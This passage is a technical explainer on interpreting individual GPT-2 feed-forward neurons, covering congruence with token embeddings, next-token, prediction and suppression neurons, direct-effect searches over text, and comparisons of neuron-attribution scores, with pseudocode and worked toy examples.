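This correlation across positions is hard to interpret because of the boosting pattern. If the neuron activates when the stream already favours " an", the share would rise with activation even if the neuron added very little. Miller and Neo also found several other neurons with fairly high congruence with " an", and suggested that these might produce some of the " an" predictions, which would explain part of the noise.

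The test also looks at the model's top prediction rather than the correct next token. GPT-2 Large ranked " an" first only about 1,500 times, while the text contained it about 12,000 times, so the model ranked " an" first in at most about one in eight of the places where it was correct. Miller and Neo described this as systematic under-prediction and suggested that smaller models default to " a" because it is more common. Kim and Lee found a similar bias in the newer models they tested, which favoured "a" before invented words starting with a consonant more strongly than they favoured "an" before invented words starting with a vowel.

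The count doesn't show that GPT-2's probabilities for " an" are too low, though. Suppose the text leaves the next noun open, and " a" is correct 50% of the time and " an" 20%. A model with exactly those probabilities would rank " a" first every time and never count as predicting " an". At the 10,500 or more places where " an" was correct but not ranked first, neuron 892 may still have raised the logit for " an", and the test would have missed this. Calculating the neuron's direct effect wherever " an" follows would include those cases.

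### One neuron, chosen by hand

Miller and Neo acknowledged that the patching result shows the neuron's importance only for the one pair of prompts they used, so they also examined the neuron's weights and its behaviour in other text. The hackathon's judges gave the original entry an average of 4.4 for reproducibility but 2.8 for generality.

One reader asked why the researchers had chosen "a" and "an" over, say, "this" and "that". The choice matters because someone who tried many simple tasks and reported only the cleanest could make single-neuron mechanisms seem much more common than they are. The researchers replied that there wasn't much reason for it. It was the first thing they investigated, and they continued because they were excited to find that one neuron mattered so much. This addresses the concern that they had discarded other attempts, but a single case can't show how common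 such neurons are.

Patching is also a slow way to find more such neurons, because each case needs a pair of prompts that differ in the right way. The output weights can be read without any prompts, so Miller and Neo used them to look for other pairs of neurons and tokens. Neo, Cohen and Barez later named these next-token neurons in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), and used congruence to find them automatically in GPT-2 and Pythia, another family of open models.

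## Searching the output weights

A neuron's congruence with a token depends only on fixed weights, so one can calculate it for every neuron and every token without running GPT-2 on any text. For GPT-2 Large, the results form a table of 184,320 neurons by 50,257 tokens, or about 9.3 billion entries. A modern graphics card can compute them in seconds, but storing them all would take about 37 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. It is easier to process one layer at a time, which takes about 1 gigabyte, and keep only the highest few values for each neuron and each token.

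Each row shows which tokens' scores a neuron raises or lowers when active, and each column shows which neurons would raise a given token's score. Nearly every entry is nonzero, so researchers need a rule for deciding which entries are meaningful. Some have looked for neurons that single out one token, and others for neurons that affect a group of related tokens.

### What a row contains

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* gives good early evidence that the rows are worth reading. The paper splits a neuron's effect on a token into a "static score" (the congruence) and a "dynamic coefficient" (the activation). The researchers sampled 10 neurons from each layer of GPT-2 Small, ranked the vocabulary by static score, and gave each neuron's top 30 tokens to graduate students in natural language processing. The students looked for patterns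 shared by at least four tokens. One neuron's top tokens included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi". Another's were words such as "which", "whose" and "whom".

The students connected 37% of the top tokens to a pattern. People can find patterns in almost any list, so the researchers also included random vectors with the same average and spread as the real ones, and the students connected 16% of those vectors' top tokens to a pattern. The relative difference was larger for patterns of meaning, which covered 25% of the top tokens for real neurons and 4% for random vectors. The rows contain real structure, but most of the top tokens didn't fit any pattern the students noticed. The researchers think these percentages understate the structure, because many tokens are fragments of words and some patterns require specialist knowledge to spot.

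Splitting the layer into neurons also helped. When the students examined the output of a whole feed-forward layer, they connected only 12% of the top tokens to a pattern, excluding punctuation and very common words.

The researchers also tested whether neurons build a prediction by raising the favoured token or by lowering its competitors. In each layer of GPT-2 Medium, they examined the 10 neurons that wrote the longest vectors. When a layer moved the model's eventual prediction into first place, these neurons gave that token an average score of 1.3, and the highest of the ten scores averaged 8.5. When a layer moved the leading token out of first place, they gave that token an average score of 0.1. Tokens therefore seem to lose first place mainly because others overtake them. These scores leave out the final LayerNorm, so they aren't direct logit effects, but they can be used to compare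 tokens at the same position.

In another experiment, the researchers used the rows to pick 10 neurons whose top tokens included words such as "safe" and "thank". They held these neurons' activations at 3 while GPT-2 continued a set of provocative prompts. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 21.7 to 25.3. So the output weights gave a fair idea of what these neurons would do when active. But the fixed activations also affected later layers, so the result is a total effect. It also doesn't show what the neurons do at their natural activations.

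The students needed an average of 8.5 minutes per neuron. At that rate, reading every row of GPT-2 Large would take about 26,000 hours, so a search of the whole model has to be automatic.

### Pairing one neuron with one token

The paper concluded that GPT-2's neurons tend to favour general concepts rather than specific tokens. Neurons like the " an" neuron, which Miller and Neo had found by patching, may therefore be exceptions. They searched GPT-2 Large for others, hoping to find a neuron whose activation tracked the prediction of its token even more closely. They reasoned that if only one neuron strongly favours a token, the model has to rely on that neuron whenever it predicts the token. Their first search had three steps:

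1. For each token, find the neuron with the highest congruence.
2. Subtract the second-highest congruence for the same token.
3. Rank the tokens by the size of this gap.

One neuron found this way was neuron 1921 in layer 28, paired with " though". Miller and Neo used the same 10 million tokens as for the " an" neuron to plot how often " though" was the top prediction at each level of the neuron's activation. The plot was much messier than the one for " an".

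The texts that activated the neuron most strongly continued sometimes with " though" and sometimes with " however". The search had compared neurons only within the " though" column, so it missed that " however" also stood out in this neuron's row. Each time the neuron was active and GPT-2 predicted " however", this appeared on the plot as a failure to predict " though".

The second search required the neuron and the token to single each other out, which Miller and Neo called mutual exclusivity:

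1. For each token, find the most congruent neuron.
2. For each neuron, find the most congruent token.
3. Keep the pairs that appear on both lists.
4. For each pair, calculate how far the neuron leads the next neuron for that token, and how far the token leads the next token for that neuron.
5. Multiply the two leads and rank the pairs by the result.

The invented table below shows how the two searches differ:

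| Neuron | " though" | " however" | " tea" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8.5 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 7 |

The first search ranks " though" highest because neuron A leads the next neuron by 9 − 2 = 7, while for " tea", neuron C leads by 6. In the second search, neuron A and " though" are each other's best match, but " though" leads " however" by just 0.5 in A's row, so the pair scores 7 × 0.5 = 3.5. Neuron C and " tea" rank first with 6 × 6 = 36. Step 3 removes neuron B because its best token is " however", whose best neuron is A.

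In GPT-2 Large, the highest-scoring pair was neuron 4142 in layer 33 and the token "i", without a space in front. Miller and Neo tested the five highest-scoring pairs on the 10 million tokens of text and found a strong correlation between activation and prediction in each. One of the five pairs was neuron 4549 in layer 34 and the token "an", without a space in front. This neuron is different from the " an" neuron.

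Five out of five is a promising result, but these were the most extreme pairs in the model. Miller and Neo didn't test pairs further down the ranking, so their results don't show where the search stops being reliable. As with the " an" neuron, the correlations can't show how much each neuron adds to a preference GPT-2 already has. Miller and Neo acknowledged that they didn't know whether congruence measures how much a neuron contributes to predicting a token.

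Because the search selects the cleanest pairs, requiring mutual exclusivity also rejects neurons that may have large effects. If two neurons promote " tea" equally, neither ranks above the other, so any pair involving " tea" scores zero even if each neuron adds 2 logits whenever " tea" is correct.

### Next-token neurons and the heads that activate them

Neo and colleagues used a simpler score that doesn't require exclusivity. A neuron's score is its highest congruence with any token:

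score of a neuron = maximum over all tokens *t* of **w** · **e**ₜ

Here **w** is the neuron's output weights and **e**ₜ is the token's embedding, which in GPT-2 is also its unembedding vector. A neuron with a high score is a next-token neuron. This definition includes the " though" neuron even though it also favours " however".

To decide where to look, they found the best neuron for each token in GPT-2 Large. Most were in the later layers, so they took the 40 highest-scoring neurons from each of the last five layers, 200 in all. They considered only neurons whose token was a whole word. They also applied the method to GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium and two Pythia models, taking 20 neurons from each of the last three or four layers. Their examples include neuron 364 in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large, which favours "number", and neuron 822 in layer 11 of GPT-2 Small, which favours "time".

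The main purpose of the study was to find out which attention heads activate these neurons. For each neuron, the procedure was as follows:

1. Run 10,000 passages from the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most.
2. Cut text from the start of each passage for as long as the neuron keeps at least 80% of its activation, and discard any passage that is still longer than 100 tokens.
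3. Take the dot product of each attention head's output with the neuron's input weights. Call a head active if its result is more than two standard deviations above the average.
4. Choose heads that are active on between 25% and 75% of the passages, and ask GPT-4 to explain what distinguishes the two groups.
5. Give GPT-4 only this explanation and ask it to guess whether the head is active on 10 new passages.

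Some heads activated a neuron only in particular phrases. For the "number" neuron, one head was active in rankings such as "peaked at number one", and another before identification numbers, as in "passport number". A head connected to an "as" neuron was active in "will be available as early as" but not in "other kinds of work, such as". A next-token neuron can therefore help predict a word in several unrelated uses. It writes the same vector each time, and different heads detect the different contexts.

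The numerical results are weaker than these examples suggest. Neo and colleagues scored each explanation by averaging GPT-4's accuracy when it guessed "active" and its accuracy when it guessed "inactive". Random guessing would score about 0.5. The mean score was 0.575 for next-token neurons in GPT-2 Large and 0.558 for randomly chosen neurons in the same layers. A statistical test found a clear difference between the two sets of scores, but a gap of 0.017 between the means has little practical importance. Next-token neurons in GPT-2 Medium and Small had higher means, at 0.610 and 0.650, but the random neurons came from GPT-2 Large, so these figures don't show that next-token neurons in the smaller models differ from other neurons in the same layers.

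GPT-4 may be partly responsible for the low scores. Some heads were active when a passage repeated an earlier phrase and the neuron's token was about to complete it. Because each passage repeated a different phrase, GPT-4 tended to miss the repetition and describe the passages as longer or more complex instead.

The researchers then set individual heads to zero. The probability of the neuron's token fell more on passages where the head was active than on those where it was inactive. The difference was statistically significant in all three GPT-2 models, but the changes in probability were small. Neo and colleagues suggest that other heads may have had the same effect, or may have compensated for the zeroed head.

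Even a large drop wouldn't have shown that the head worked through the neuron, because setting a head to zero also removes its direct effect on the logits and its influence on every other neuron. A more specific test would remove the head's output only from the input to the next-token neuron.

### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

Searching for a single token means that a neuron favouring " though" and " however" looks like a flawed " though" neuron. Gurnee and colleagues instead considered the neuron's effects on the whole vocabulary. They identified three patterns:

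- A prediction neuron raises the scores of a coherent set of tokens and leaves most others nearly unchanged.
- A suppression neuron lowers the scores of such a set and leaves most others nearly unchanged.
- A partition neuron splits the vocabulary into two large groups, raising one and lowering the other.

Three statistics can distinguish these patterns without anyone reading the tokens. Variance is the average squared difference between the neuron's effects and their mean, so it is high when the neuron changes the scores of many tokens by a large amount. Skew and kurtosis use the same differences, measured in standard deviations. Skew is the average of their cubes. It is positive when a few tokens' effects are far above the rest and negative when a few are far below. Kurtosis is the average of their fourth powers, which makes it very sensitive to a few extreme tokens. A bell curve has a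 kurtosis of 3.

Suppose a vocabulary has only 100 tokens, four of which are years. A prediction neuron adds 3 to the score of each year and nothing to the other 96 tokens. The mean effect is 0.12, so the years are 2.88 above the mean and the other tokens are 0.12 below it. The variance is

(4 × 2.88² + 96 × 0.12²) / 100 ≈ 0.35

and the standard deviation is about 0.59. Each year is therefore about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, and each other token is 0.2 below it. Averaging the cubes gives a skew of 4.7, and averaging the fourth powers gives a kurtosis of 23. The same calculation for three other invented neurons gives:

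| Neuron | Effect on the 100 tokens | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | +3 on 4 years, 0 on the rest | 0.35 | 4.7 | 23 |
| Suppression | −3 on 4 years, 0 on the rest | 0.35 | −4.7 | 23 |
| Partition | +2 on 50 tokens, −2 on the other 50 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| No pattern | Bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |

High kurtosis identifies the prediction and suppression neurons, and the sign of the skew distinguishes between them. The partition neuron has the lowest kurtosis of the four because none of its effects is unusual compared with its other effects, so finding it requires variance.

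Kurtosis depends heavily on how many tokens a neuron strongly affects. In GPT-2's full vocabulary, a neuron that raised 100 tokens by the same amount and left the rest at zero would have a kurtosis of about 500, compared with about 50,000 if it raised only one. Real neurons also have small effects on all the other tokens, which lowers these figures, but a neuron that affects a large family of words can still have a lower kurtosis than one that affects a handful.

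The three statistics also can't tell whether the tokens have anything in common. A neuron that raised "1970", " tea", "(" and " though" by 3 would have exactly the same variance, skew and kurtosis as the invented year neuron. To identify the sets, Gurnee and colleagues used automatic labels, such as whether a token contains a digit or is all in capitals, and calculated how much of the variation each label explained:

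share explained = 1 − (average variance within the two groups) / (total variance)

The average weights each group by its share of the tokens. In the toy vocabulary, the label "is a year" explains all of the year neuron's variation, because the neuron has the same effect on every token within each group. If six other tokens contain digits, the label "contains a digit" explains only 37.5%, because the neuron raises the scores of four of the ten digit tokens and has no effect on the other six. Such labels can be used to find only sets that someone defined in advance.

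### Years, and the pattern by depth

One of the clearest prediction neurons in GPT-2 Medium raises the scores of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly used as years. Another neuron in the same model lowers the scores of the same numbers. The researchers also found a neuron that suppresses tokens containing an opening bracket, and several groups of neurons that all affect the same set of tokens. Such neurons would do badly in Miller and Neo's second search, because each affects many tokens at once and other neurons affect those tokens almost as strongly.

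Gurnee and colleagues calculated kurtosis and skew for every neuron in their five separately trained copies of GPT-2 Medium. Prediction neurons become increasingly common from about halfway through the model, followed by a sudden shift towards suppression neurons at the very end. This pattern was highly consistent across the five copies, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. In the later layers, nearly all neurons with close counterparts in the other copies were prediction, suppression or partition neurons.

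GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which could have produced a misleading version of this pattern. A neuron that writes the vector for " tea" might be raising the score of " tea" as the next token, or it might be recording that " tea" appeared in the input, for later layers to use. The output weights look the same in both cases. Pythia has separate matrices, so alignment with its unembedding doesn't imply alignment with its input vectors. The researchers repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found largely the same pattern. The trend by depth therefore doesn't depend on the shared matrix, though this doesn't settle what any particular GPT-2 neuron does.

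*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* concluded that feed-forward layers work mainly by promoting tokens. It also found that some neurons in the last two layers of GPT-2 Medium strongly lower the score of the leading token, which fits Gurnee and colleagues' later argument that late layers both promote and suppress tokens. The earlier paper's conclusion about promotion describes the earlier layers better than the last ones.

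Unexpectedly, the suppression neurons that lower the scores of years are active far more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons activate when a year is plausible but not certain, and that several prediction and suppression neurons together produce a better-calibrated estimate than any one of them could. In "The band formed in", for example, the next token might be "1970" or " London", so one group of neurons could raise the scores of years while another limits the increase.

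A search based only on when neurons activate would find that these suppression neurons are closely associated with years, and might list them as neurons that predict years. Their output weights show that they actually lower the scores of year tokens.

### When a high congruence misleads

Miller and Neo measured congruence with a dot product, which depends on both the length and the direction of a neuron's output weights. One reader asked why they hadn't used cosine similarity, which ignores length, since a model could double a neuron's input weights and halve its output weights without changing much. This makes the length of the output weights alone somewhat arbitrary. Miller and Neo replied that the logits depend on the dot product. A neuron whose output weights are 100 times as long as another's, in the same direction, has 100 times the effect at the same activation. They agreed that the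 input weights could matter too, and suggested multiplying congruence by the average squared input weight.

The neuron with the highest congruence doesn't always add the most to a token's logit, because its direct effect is its activation multiplied by its congruence, divided by the LayerNorm scale. Suppose one neuron has a congruence of 10 with " tea" but never exceeds an activation of 1, while another has a congruence of 4 and reaches an activation of 5. With a LayerNorm scale of 12, the first adds at most 0.83 logits and the second up to 1.67. Ranking by cosine similarity has the same problem, because it doesn't account for activation either.

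Training limits the problem to some extent. The usual penalty on large weights depends on the sum of the squared lengths of the input and output weights. Lengths of 1 and 4 give a penalty of 17, while lengths of 2 and 2 give 8 for nearly the same behaviour, so training favours balanced lengths. The trade-off between the lengths is only approximate because GELU isn't linear. The model can also change the size of a neuron's input through LayerNorm's gain, which probably isn't penalised. Multiplying congruence by activations measured on real text would avoid the problem, but the search would then need more than the weights.

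The choice matters less for kurtosis and skew. Doubling a neuron's output weights doubles all its effects, which multiplies their variance by four but leaves their kurtosis and skew unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues compared layers using cosine similarity, which also removes differences in length between the token vectors.

**Rare tokens.** Some tokens have a high congruence with many neurons. Miller and Neo found that the highest values in their table often belonged to strange tokens that hardly ever occur in text. At first these tokens all seemed to match one neuron, number 3354 in layer 35, but they also ranked near the top for many others. Miller and Neo suspected hubness, a property of high-dimensional spaces in which a few points are close neighbours of unusually many others.

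McCormick, in *Patterns and Messages*, ran into the same problem in GPT-2 Small. The closest matches to a vector were often very common tokens, such as "the" and "and", or very rare ones, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp". McCormick hid these results and found that some of the remaining neurons made sense. For example, neuron 2361 in layer 10 has input weights that match "baseball" and output weights that match "player". But far fewer neurons had interpretable output weights than interpretable input weights. McCormick also acknowledges that hiding common tokens would hide a neuron that really predicts "the".

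A better filter would compare each congruence with the other values in the same column. A congruence of 6 is unremarkable for a rare token whose congruences across all neurons average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, but a congruence of 4 would be striking for a token whose average is 0 and whose standard deviation is 0.5. Subtracting the average token vector from the unembedding, as Gurnee and colleagues did, removes what all tokens share but leaves what rare tokens have in common.

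Neurons that favour rare tokens may still be useful. In the last layers of GPT-2 Medium, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* found neurons with very large effects that mostly promote unlikely tokens. They tended to be active when the text was at most three tokens long or the next token was easy to guess. The researchers suggested that these neurons keep the highest-scoring tokens in the same order, so that a prediction the model has already made can pass through unchanged. A search of the output weights would list these neurons under tokens that almost never come next.

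Variants of one word, such as " an", " An", "An" and "an", may have similar vectors. A neuron that favours one will then tend to favour the others, which reduces its lead in Miller and Neo's second search even though the variants are all the same word. An easy remedy is to group the variants and measure the neuron's lead over the best token outside the group. For " an", the other variants did little harm, perhaps because " An" and "An" are much less common and "an" had a clearly lower congruence.

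Whether to group " though" and " however" is harder to decide because it depends on the aim. Grouping them is useful for finding neurons that make a contrasting word more likely at this point in the sentence, but not for explaining why GPT-2 scored one above the other, since a neuron that raises both scores equally doesn't change the difference between them.

**Neurons that are rarely active.** A neuron can have the highest congruence in the table and still contribute nothing, because it is never active when its token comes next. How often it is active overall doesn't show whether this is the case, since a neuron for an uncommon word should be inactive most of the time. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons with counterparts in other copies of GPT-2 are usually inactive but occasionally very active, as one would expect of neurons that respond to something specific.

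Suppose " however" is the next token at one position in 2,000, and two neurons with identical output weights are each active at one position in 4,000. If the first is active only where " however" follows, it helps at half of those positions. If the second is active only elsewhere, it makes " however" more likely only where that token is wrong. Both neurons get the same score in the table of congruences. Finding the 20 passages that activate each neuron most would probably distinguish them, but Neo and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest activations cover only part of a neuron's behaviour. A neuron might predict its token reliably at an activation of 10 but have no clear connection with it at 1 or 2, and most of its activations may be that weak.

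## Searching running text for neurons that favour the token that follows

Running GPT-2 on ordinary text reveals differences between neurons that can't be seen from the weights alone. For example, two neurons may have the same output weights, but only one is active where " however" comes next. The text also contains the correct next token, so nobody has to decide in advance which token a neuron might favour. A search can calculate every neuron's direct effect on the score of the next token at millions of positions and combine the results.

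This approach also works for neurons that favour several tokens. Nanda gives the hypothetical example of a neuron that detects "ice cream" and writes a vector promoting " sundae", " parlour" and " cone". A search for exclusive pairs of neurons and tokens would exclude this neuron, but a search of running text would count it whenever any of the three words follows.

### One pass over the text

At each position, the search looks up the unembedding vector of the token that follows and applies the direct-effect formula to every neuron. The pseudocode below uses GPT-2's original weights, a zero baseline and mean-subtracted effects. `sigma[p]` is the LayerNorm scale at position *p*, and each operation on a layer applies to all its neurons at once.

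```
average = mean of all rows of U

for each passage in the corpus:
    run GPT-2 and keep the activations and sigma
    for each position p except the last:
        correct = token at p + 1
        v = gain * (U[correct] - average)
        v = v - mean(v)
        for each layer L:
            effect = activation[L, p] * (W_out[L] @ v) / sigma[p]
            total[L]  += effect
            helped[L] += (effect > 0.01) and (activation[L, p] > 0)
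            update each neuron's 20 largest and 20 smallest effects
        positions += 1

mean_effect  = total / positions
share_helped = helped / positions
```

For GPT-2 Small and 10 million tokens, storing every neuron's effect at every position would take about 1.5 terabytes. Storing only the running totals, plus the 40 most extreme effects for each neuron and where they occurred, takes about 12 megabytes.

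The search takes little more computation than running the model. GPT-2 Small needs roughly 124 million multiplications per token, about one per parameter, and the extra dot products add 36,864 × 768, or about 28 million. A graphics card that sustains 5 trillion of these multiplications per second, along with the accompanying additions, would process 10 million tokens in about 5 minutes for GPT-2 Small and about 34 minutes for GPT-2 Large. Real runs take longer because the card also spends time moving data.

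At a given position, the search needs only each neuron's effect on the correct token. In GPT-2 Small, that is 36,864 numbers, compared with 1.85 billion for the effects of all neurons on all tokens. Subtracting the average effect over the vocabulary doesn't require the other numbers either, because the code subtracts the average token vector first.

One could still calculate the table of congruences once and look up a column at each position. This would save arithmetic on a long text, but the table takes 7.4 gigabytes even for GPT-2 Small. Storing only the columns for the most common tokens saves much of the same arithmetic.

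### How the choice of ranking changes the result

Each neuron now has millions of effects, and there are several reasonable ways to rank neurons by them. The table shows three invented neurons over 1 million positions. When neuron A is active, it also adds 0.5 to the logit of the highest-ranked wrong token. Neuron B adds 0.045 to that logit, and neuron C doesn't affect it.

| Neuron | Effect on the correct token | Mean effect | Largest effect | Positions helped | Mean gain over the best wrong token |
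|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 at 1,000 positions | 0.004 | 4 | 0.1% | 0.0035 |
| B | +0.05 at 300,000 positions | 0.015 | 0.05 | 30% | 0.0015 |
| C | +2 at 40,000 positions, −2 at 30,000 | 0.020 | 2 | 4% | 0.020 |

Each of the four measures ranks the neurons differently. B has a higher mean effect than A because it is active 300 times as often, but A has the larger maximum effect because it is 80 times as strong when active. A also ranks above B in the last column, because B raises the score of the correct token's main competitor by nine-tenths as much as it raises the correct token's score.

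The mean effect is a good measure of how much a neuron contributes over the whole text, but it can hide large negative effects. C ranks first even though it lowers the correct token's logit at 30,000 positions. Its mean of 0.020 combines 0.08 from the positions where it helps and −0.06 from those where it hurts, so the two parts are worth recording separately.

Ranking neurons by their largest effect finds specialised ones like A. However, a single strange position can put a neuron at the top, so ranking by the average of each neuron's 20 largest effects is safer. Skipping the first few positions of each passage also makes sense, because some neurons in GPT-2's last layers have very large effects when the text is only a few tokens long.

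The share of positions a neuron helps depends on how large an effect must be to count as help. If any positive effect counts, an active neuron unrelated to the text would "help" at about half of all positions, because its dot product with an unrelated token is about as likely to be positive as negative. The pseudocode counts only effects above 0.01, but this threshold is arbitrary, and B would drop from 30% to zero at a threshold of 0.1.

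Comparing the correct token with a single wrong one leaves out all the other competitors. A broader comparison uses the approximation for small changes in log probability, which weights each token by its probability:

gain in log probability ≈ *a* × **w** · (**v**ₜ − sum of *p*ⱼ**v**ⱼ over all tokens) / σ

Here *p*ⱼ is the probability of token *j*, and the other symbols are the same as in the direct-effect formula. The sum is one vector per position, shared by all neurons, so this version doesn't need the full table either. The vector in brackets, divided by σ, is the gradient of the correct token's log probability with respect to the final residual stream when the scale is held fixed. It points in the direction in which a small addition to the stream would raise this log probability most.

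This measure scores neurons lower where the prediction is already nearly certain, which often happens in the middle of a word. Nanda's example is "nappies", which can split into " n", "app" and "ies". Suppose GPT-2 gives "ies" a probability of 99%, and a neuron contributes 3 logits to it and nothing to any other token. Removing the neuron would lower the probability to 83%, a loss of 0.17 in log probability. The approximation gives only 0.03, because it is accurate only for small changes. It is good enough to narrow down a long list of neurons, but the exact calculation is better for the shortlist.

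### Ruling out frequency and luck

Common tokens can dominate the mean effect. Grouping the positions by the token that follows shows why:

mean effect = sum over all tokens of (share of positions where the token follows) × (congruence) × (average of *a*/σ at those positions)

If " the" is the next token at 5% of positions, a neuron that adds 0.5 to its logit at every position would have a mean effect of 0.025. That is higher than the mean effect of any neuron in the table, but the neuron would act like a fixed bias and wouldn't help GPT-2 predict where " the" comes next.

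Shuffling the correct tokens between positions exposes such neurons, because the shuffled tokens have the same frequencies as the real ones but no connection to the text before them. The " the" neuron still scores 0.025 after shuffling, so subtracting its shuffled score from its real score leaves zero. A neuron that is active only before the fairly rare token it favours has a shuffled score near zero, so the subtraction barely changes its score.

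Subtracting the neuron's average activation from each activation gives nearly the same result, and the two corrections would agree exactly on average if the LayerNorm scale were constant. Under both, a suppression neuron also scores well for being inactive where the token it suppresses comes next. Requiring the uncorrected effect to be positive as well removes these cases.

Even after this correction, a neuron for a rare word can contribute only a little to the mean. Averaging the effects for each token first, then giving every token equal weight, moves such neurons up the ranking. This method needs a minimum number of occurrences per token, because an average over five occurrences is unreliable.

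With 36,864 neurons to choose from, some will also rank highly by luck. For example, neuron A's 1,000 positions might all come from one file that repeats the same licence text. To guard against this, one can choose neurons on one set of documents and recalculate their effects on another, keeping the threshold and average activations from the first set. The split should be by document, because two halves of the same file can share phrases. Testing on a different kind of text, such as code instead of news, shows how well the result generalises.

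Random neurons are a further comparison, but they should come from the same layer as the candidates, have output weights of similar length, and be active about as often. Removing an inactive neuron changes almost nothing, so a comparison with arbitrary neurons is too easy to pass. Another option is to keep each neuron's activations but swap its output weights with those of another neuron in the same layer. This shows how large an effect the original neuron's pattern of activity would produce by chance.

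### Texts with the largest effect and texts with the highest activation

Nanda proposed collecting the texts where each neuron has the largest direct effect on the correct next token's logit, and comparing them with the texts that activate that neuron most, which Neuroscope already lists. He also suggested looking at the most negative effects to find neurons that systematically lower the correct token's logit, and working out why they do.

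The two lists can differ because a neuron's effect depends on which token follows. For example, a hypothetical neuron might have a congruence of 6 with " tea" and 1 with " coffee", and a LayerNorm scale of 12. If its activation is 6 in a text where " coffee" follows, its effect on the correct token is 0.5 logits. If its activation is 4 in a text where " tea" follows, its effect is 2 logits. The " coffee" text therefore ranks higher by activation but lower by effect.

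If the lists largely agree, the neuron is most active when a token it promotes comes next. The " an" neuron in GPT-2 Large probably behaves this way, judging by its Neuroscope texts. If the lists have little in common, the neuron may detect a context in which many words could follow, act mainly through later layers, or suppress the tokens that usually come next.

A list of texts with the largest effects always makes a neuron look good at predicting its favoured token, because it leaves out every position where that token didn't follow. Even a neuron that favoured " tea" but was active at random would produce a list of texts in which " tea" comes next. To correct for this, one can count how often " tea" follows across all positions where the neuron is about as active as in the listed texts. If it follows no more often than in the corpus as a whole, the list shows only what the output weights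 already showed.

Neurons that lower the correct token's logit aren't necessarily harmful. Suppose that, without a certain neuron, GPT-2 would give " York" a probability of 99% in contexts where it is correct 90% of the time. The neuron lowers the logit of " York" by 2.4, which reduces its probability to 90%. When " York" is correct, its log probability falls by 0.10. In the other 10% of cases, the correct token's probability rises tenfold, which adds 2.3 to its log probability. On average, the neuron raises the correct token's log probability by 0.14, even though its mean direct effect on that token's logit is −2.16.

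The gradient approximation would miss this neuron. Once the probability of " York" is right on average, small changes to it make no difference on average, so the neuron's estimated gain is zero. A search for useful suppression neurons therefore has to calculate the effect of removing a neuron's whole contribution.

No published study appears to have carried out either of Nanda's projects across a whole GPT-2 model, but some work gives partial answers. The search for negative effects should find neurons like Gurnee and colleagues' year-suppressing neurons, which are more active when a year follows. Work on labelling features extracted from newer models offers some evidence on how the two lists compare. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, introduced an automatic labelling method for Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such features. The method takes into account the tokens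 whose logits a feature raises most, and Lin reports that it is better at identifying features that promote a particular next token. This suggests that high-activation texts alone can leave a feature's effect on the output unclear.

### Eight scores tested by removing ten neurons

Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, tested which scores find neurons that matter for a known correct token. They used GPT-2 Large and Llama-7B, a larger open model with 32 layers of 11,008 feed-forward neurons each. The prompts came from TriviaQA, and each answer was a language, capital, country, colour, number or month. They kept only sentences where the correct token was among the model's top ten predictions and ranked above other words of the same type. This left 1,350 sentences for GPT-2 Large and 3,141 for Llama-7B.

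For each sentence, Yu and Ananiadou used each score to pick ten feed-forward neurons. They set those neurons' weights to zero, ran the model again, and measured the correct token's probability, log probability and reciprocal rank (1 if the token comes first, 0.5 if it comes second, and so on). Removing the neurons picked using a better score should lower all three.

| Score used to pick ten neurons | GPT-2 Large: reciprocal rank | GPT-2 Large: probability | GPT-2 Large: log probability | Llama-7B: probability |
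|---|---|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 0.361 | 7.1% | −3.15 | 21.5% |
| Increase in log probability | 0.201 | 3.4% | −4.06 | 9.2% |
| Log probability from the neuron's vector alone | 0.214 | 3.6% | −3.91 | 10.8% |
| Increase in probability | 0.219 | 3.7% | −3.92 | 10.0% |
| Size of activation × 1/rank of the token | 0.232 | 4.0% | −3.80 | 13.0% |
| 1/rank of the token | 0.306 | 5.8% | −3.40 | 18.1% |
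| Length of the output weights | 0.363 | 7.1% | −3.14 | 21.3% |
| Size of activation × length of the output weights | 0.394 | 8.1% | −3.06 | 22.6% |
| Size of activation | 0.439 | 8.6% | −3.10 | 22.9% |

"Rank" here means the correct token's position when the whole vocabulary is sorted by the product of the neuron's output weights and the unembedding.

The best-performing score measures how much the correct token's log probability rises when the neuron's vector is added to the residual stream at the neuron's own layer. Removing the ten neurons selected with this score cut the correct token's probability by about half in GPT-2 Large and by more than half in Llama-7B. Yang and colleagues later used a similar score in *ACE*.

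Removing the ten most active neurons raised the probability of the correct answer from 7.1% to 8.6%. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that very active neurons may favour competing tokens. This is another reason to expect Nanda's two lists to differ, since a neuron's activation alone doesn't show which token it favours.

To explain why the existing stream matters, they use a toy vocabulary of four tokens with logits of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first token starts with a probability of 3%. A neuron that adds 3, 1, 1 and 1 to the logits raises this to 20%. One that adds 6, 4, 4 and 4 gives the same result, although it adds twice as much to the first token. Doubling the original neuron's activation, so that it adds 6, 2, 2 and 2, raises the probability to 64%. The benefit depends on the neuron's activation, its effects on the other tokens, and the existing logits. Scoring the neuron's vector alone misses only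 the existing logits.

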